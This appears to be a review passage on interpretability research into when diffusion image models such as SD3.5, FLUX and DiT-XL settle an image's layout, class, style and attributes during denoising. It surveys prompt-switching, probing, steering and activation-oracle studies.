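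Experiments that switch the prompt partway through a run broadly agree. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025) started with a neutral prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", added a word such as "old" at a chosen step, and used a vision-language model to check whether the finished image showed the added concept. They repeated this at every step for about 800 combinations of concept and setting in five models, including FLUX.1 [dev], SD3.5 and PixArt-α.

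Style, weather, season and time of day had to be added to the prompt early. Age and gender could be added later, and accessories latest of all. On a scale from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image), adding a physical trait in SD3.5 succeeded half the time at 0.69, and adding an accessory succeeded half the time at 0.53. Concepts that didn't suit the setting, such as a horse in a living room, also had to be added early. FLUX.1 and SD3.5 fixed the image's content earlier than the other models, but this comparison is rougher than the one between concepts because the models' steps fall at different noise levels.

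Görgün and colleagues also chose seeds whose original image lacked the concept. This makes it easier to isolate the prompt's effect, but it excludes seeds whose noise would have produced the concept anyway.

*Strike a POSE* (2026) attributes how a person is depicted to the high-noise steps. For the first few steps, its method uses a prediction that favours no gender, then it follows the prompt for a man or a woman. If the neutral phase lasts too long, the image may not show the requested gender. *CAST* (2026) decoded a preview at every step and found that the preview's CLIP similarity to the prompt rose steeply, then levelled off 11% of the way through the run in SD3.5-Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2 [dev]. This measures when the prompt's content becomes readable in the preview, but switching to a different prompt might still change the image after that.

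The number of objects depends on both the prompt and the noise, which can conflict. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the same noise often produced the same number of objects whatever number the prompt specified, and that training strengthened this tendency. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) instead tested off-the-shelf models, changing only the number word while holding the noise fixed. The layout stayed the same, but for large numbers the count changed. The noise therefore determines where objects go more strongly than how many there are, at least without special training on counting.

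### Symmetry breaking and the loss of locality

Symmetry breaking is physicists' term for the point at which a run becomes committed to one of several kinds of picture. At high noise, the same latent could still lead to a dog or a cat, but later it leads to only one of them. In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether this happens when denoising most requires the network to combine information from distant parts of the image. They used the class-conditioned DiT-XL and SD3 Medium.

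They first compared predictions on the same latent. The conditioning gap is the size of the difference between the unconditional and conditional predictions, expressed as scores:

‖s(xₜ, t) − s(xₜ, t, c)‖

The locality gap compares the normal network with a version in which each image token can attend only to image tokens within a radius r. Both gaps peaked at about t = 0.2 in DiT-XL and close to t = 1 in SD3 Medium.

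To find out when an image's class is fixed, Zhang and colleagues added noise to a clean image up to level t, then removed it without a label or prompt. The image kept its class when t was below a threshold, but often changed class when t was above it. The threshold was about 0.5 in DiT-XL and very close to 1 in SD3 Medium. Below it, the noisy latent alone is enough to determine the class.

They also switched the label on and off during generation. DiT-XL still drew a recognisable golden retriever when it received the label only between t = 0.2 and t = 0.7, but did much worse when it received the label only outside that window. When the label was present for a window only 0.1 wide, the classification error was lowest if the window began at about t = 0.4. They found similar timing when they restricted attention. With local attention throughout, DiT-XL produced many small dogs that merged into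 one another, and allowing global attention helped most in a window centred on about t = 0.4. Determining the image's content seems to require communication across the whole image.

In DiT-XL, the two gaps peak at noise levels well below the threshold found by adding noise. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the network uses the label and global attention when it no longer needs them. Measuring the gaps in units of score may also contribute to the low peaks. A score is the negative of the predicted noise divided by the noise's standard deviation, so the same difference in predicted noise gives a larger difference in score at low noise.

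The two models' thresholds are also closer than they look, because the models use different noise schedules. If t in DiT-XL is the fraction of its 1,000 training timesteps, then t = 0.5 under its standard schedule has the same ratio of noise to image as t = 0.77 in SD3's rectified flow, which is still below SD3 Medium's threshold but much closer to it. Zhang and colleagues predict that stronger models fix the image's content at higher noise, but comparing two models with different schedules and training can't establish that.

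### Reading open details from early activations

A prompt-switching experiment shows how long the prompt can change an image, but not whether the activations already contain details that the prompt leaves open. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (November 2026) tests this with its question-answering language model for SD3.5 Medium, called a "diffusion activation oracle". It works as follows:

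1. SD3.5 Medium generates a 512 × 512 image in 28 steps. The researchers record the image tokens after blocks 8, 14 and 20 of 24, in the conditional pass.
2. A small convolutional network compresses the 1,024 token vectors from one block into 64.
3. These 64 vectors take the place of 64 placeholder tokens in front of a question to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.
4. Training adjusts the convolutional network and a small set of added weights in Llama to make the right answer more likely.

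The team trained separate oracles for steps 6, 13 and 21, where the noise level t is 0.91, 0.77 and 0.47. Training used 500,000 prompts, each with one image, and about 2.5 million questions and answers. Some questions are about details given in the prompt, such as what a person is repairing, and others are about details it leaves open, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt is "capital letter a". The team tested the oracles on 3,000 questions of each kind about 1,000 new images.

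Besides the baselines with missing or shuffled activations, the team tested an off-the-shelf vision-language model that received the decoded preview from the same step. The accuracies at step 6, with Gemini 3.8 Flash judging the answers, were:

| Source of the answer | Details in the prompt | Details left open |
|---|---|---|
| no activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| shuffled activations | 22.2% | 37.5% |
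| preview image | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The oracle scores higher on details the prompt leaves open, but so do the baselines, which means those questions are easier to guess. Using the correct activations instead of shuffled ones raises the oracle's score by 33 percentage points for details in the prompt and 29 for open details. By step 6, the activations therefore contain about as much readable information about open details as about those in the prompt.

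Accuracy on details in the prompt stayed roughly the same at later steps, while accuracy on details the prompt left open tended to rise. The rise was small for layout, lighting and viewpoint, and large for texture, clothing and colour. The number of objects became much more readable only between steps 13 and 21. Low accuracy at an early step may mean that the information is missing or that the oracle fails to extract it.

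It is harder to tell how much of the readable information came from the noise, because shuffling changes the prompt too. The team did compare the oracle with a language model given the prompt and a vision-language model given both the prompt and the preview. The oracle beat both on open details at every step, so it reads more than those models could infer from the prompt.

Some of the oracle's advantage may still come from learning what SD3.5 Medium usually draws. If the model nearly always draws a dark green letter for "capital letter a", the oracle could learn this in training and answer correctly for any seed, while a language model that has never seen SD3.5's images couldn't. The comparison with previews is also uneven, because the oracle trained on activations from the same step and the vision-language model had no such training on blurred previews.

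The text tokens of an MM-DiT may also hold details that the prompt leaves open. According to *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Dahary and colleagues (October 2026) used a similar reader on text-side tokens in concurrent work and found substantial information about the final image at early steps. Joint attention could have carried this information over from the image tokens.

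### Layout before style

The order in which the oracle's answers improve matches results from an earlier study of a U-Net. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each combination of block, step and pass in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They labelled each feature with the objects that appeared where it was active, then used the features at a given step to predict where each object named in the prompt would appear in the finished image.

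At the first step, before the latent had changed, the areas predicted from the network's middle block overlapped the real ones with a mean IoU of about 0.26. The decoded preview still showed nothing recognisable. A prediction that always chose the centre of the picture would also overlap many objects, so this score alone doesn't show how much the features reveal about a particular image.

The unconditional features also gave a rough layout at the first step, though a less accurate one. This result is more informative because the unconditional pass had received only pure noise and the null prompt. Anything specific to one image in those features must therefore have come from the noise, which is consistent with coarse noise setting the layout.

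Tinaz and colleagues also intervened. They strengthened an object's features in one quarter of the image and suppressed them elsewhere, and checked whether the object moved there. In a second test, they added a feature for a style, such as "cartoon", across the whole image. This counted as a success if the image's CLIP similarity to the concept rose at all:

| | Early steps | Middle steps | Late steps |
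|---|---|---|---|
| object in the chosen quarter (25% by chance) | 80% | 35% | 23% |
| similarity to the style rises | 69% | 93% | 78% |
| visual change from the style edit (LPIPS) | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Moving an object worked well only at the start. Early style edits rearranged the picture without applying the intended style, and late ones changed little except fine texture. The strength of the edits may explain part of the difference between early and middle steps, because the strength setting for moving objects was 4,000 early and only 400 midway. Strength is less likely to explain the late failures, since the late setting was 1,000.

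Adding a feature directly to the activations bypasses the prompt, so it can work after a new prompt has lost most of its influence. This may explain why style edits work best in the middle steps, even though style had to enter the prompt early in the prompt-switching experiments. The test for style is also lenient, since the average similarity rose by only 0.021 even in the middle steps. Tinaz and colleagues expect diffusion transformers to behave similarly but did not test any.

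### Which layers settle a detail left open

In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that turn "a photo of a person" into a particular person. Their main model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, a U-Net with separate layers for self-attention (between image positions) and cross-attention. They generated images from prompts that didn't mention gender, age or race, and labelled the images with an external classifier. They trained linear probes to predict these labels from each layer's activations, averaged over the image.

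Probes worked better after self-attention than after cross-attention, and best near the middle of the network. Zaleska and colleagues propose that the choice originates in the noise and that self-attention makes it consistent. For example, hints of long hair in one place and lipstick in another would reinforce each other until all the features of the face matched. Their proposal agrees with the finding that DiT-XL needs global attention while the image's class is being fixed.

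The architecture may explain some of the gap between the probes. Cross-attention mixes text vectors that don't vary with the seed, so if the probes read its output, they can identify which person the model is drawing only from the proportions of the mixture.

Steering provides causal evidence. The team added each probe's direction to the activations, choosing at random which group to steer towards, and measured how far the proportions of the groups were from equal (0 is perfectly balanced):

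| Attribute | No steering | After cross-attention | After self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| gender | 0.564 | 0.365 | 0.085 |
| age | 0.752 | 0.612 | 0.273 |
| race | 0.558 | 0.428 | 0.298 |

Steering clearly works better in the self-attention layers, but fine-tuning gave mixed results. Fine-tuning the self-attention layers worked better for gender, while fine-tuning the cross-attention layers worked better for age (0.681 versus 0.770) and race (0.449 versus 0.524). The best layers to change therefore depend on the method, which weakens the claim that self-attention determines these attributes.

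Zaleska and colleagues also argue that the model uses different mechanisms for details the prompt leaves open and details it specifies. Probes distinguished a man generated from "a photo of a person" from one generated from "a photo of a man" with 62% accuracy, and accuracy ranged from 57% to 89% across eight such comparisons. But the prompts differed, so the activations would differ even if the mechanism were the same. A steering direction for gender derived from images with explicit prompts also balanced the results equally well (0.087 versus 0.089), so the two kinds of choice evidently share a direction that controls gender.

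The probes were weak in the first 15 steps, so the team began steering only after that. This doesn't establish when the image's content is fixed, because averaging over the image discards information about position, and a more powerful probe might have detected the content earlier.

Tests on transformers were smaller. In FLUX, steering ten selected blocks toward women raised their share from 61% to 98%, and steering toward men raised theirs from 39% to 95%. Steering can therefore also control a detail the prompt leaves open in an MM-DiT. Because FLUX combines self-attention and cross-attention in one layer, the test can't separate their effects.

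### Readable and used

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers trained to count objects and found a clear gap between what probes can decode and what the network uses. Replacing the object tokens in the middle layers changed the model's answer, although probes could barely decode the count from them. In the last layer, probes decoded the count easily, but replacing the tokens had little effect.

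The oracle's accuracy figures and the previews in *CAST* show only what can be read from the model. Görgün and colleagues intervene by changing the prompt, Zhang and colleagues by changing the conditioning and the range of attention, and the Tinaz and Zaleska groups by changing the activations.

*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* also uses the oracle to intervene. For each of eight attributes, such as "pencil sketch" or "rain", the team trained a small set of extra weights for SD3.5 Medium so that the oracle's answers at step 6 changed. To the question "What medium is the image made in?", for instance, it should answer "Pencil". They compared this with the same training through a vision-language model that received the preview, and with Concept Sliders, which trains extra weights from a pair of contrasting phrases. The table gives the share of images that showed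 the attribute, for three limits on how much the image could change on average (measured with DreamSim, a perceptual distance):

| Method | Limit 0.3 | Limit 0.4 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| vision-language model on the preview | 16.4% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| Concept Sliders | 16.8% | 56.6% | 75.8% |
| activation oracle | 40.6% | 67.6% | 81.2% |

The oracle's advantage was largest when the image had to stay close to the original. Under that constraint, it came first for seven of the eight attributes, all except a plain, minimal composition. All the methods benefited from having their strengths chosen on the same 32 prompts used to score them. The results link the oracle's readings to the generated image, since training the network to change the readings also changed the image. They don't show when the attribute was fixed, because the extra weights were active at all 28 steps.

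The team also used the oracle's gradients to rank 1,375 components, mostly attention heads and MLPs, by their estimated effect on an attribute. They then copied the outputs of the top components between two runs that had the same noise but whose prompts differed in one attribute, such as a red or a blue door. Copying four components changed the attribute in 56% of cases and copying 32 changed it in 86%, compared with 8% and 13% for random components. These effects are strong for so few components, but language models did all the judging and the team tested only SD3.5 Medium.

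Since the two runs share their noise, the copied components show how the network carries out an instruction in the prompt. Testing whether the same components also determine a detail that the prompt leaves open would require two runs with the same prompt and different noise.
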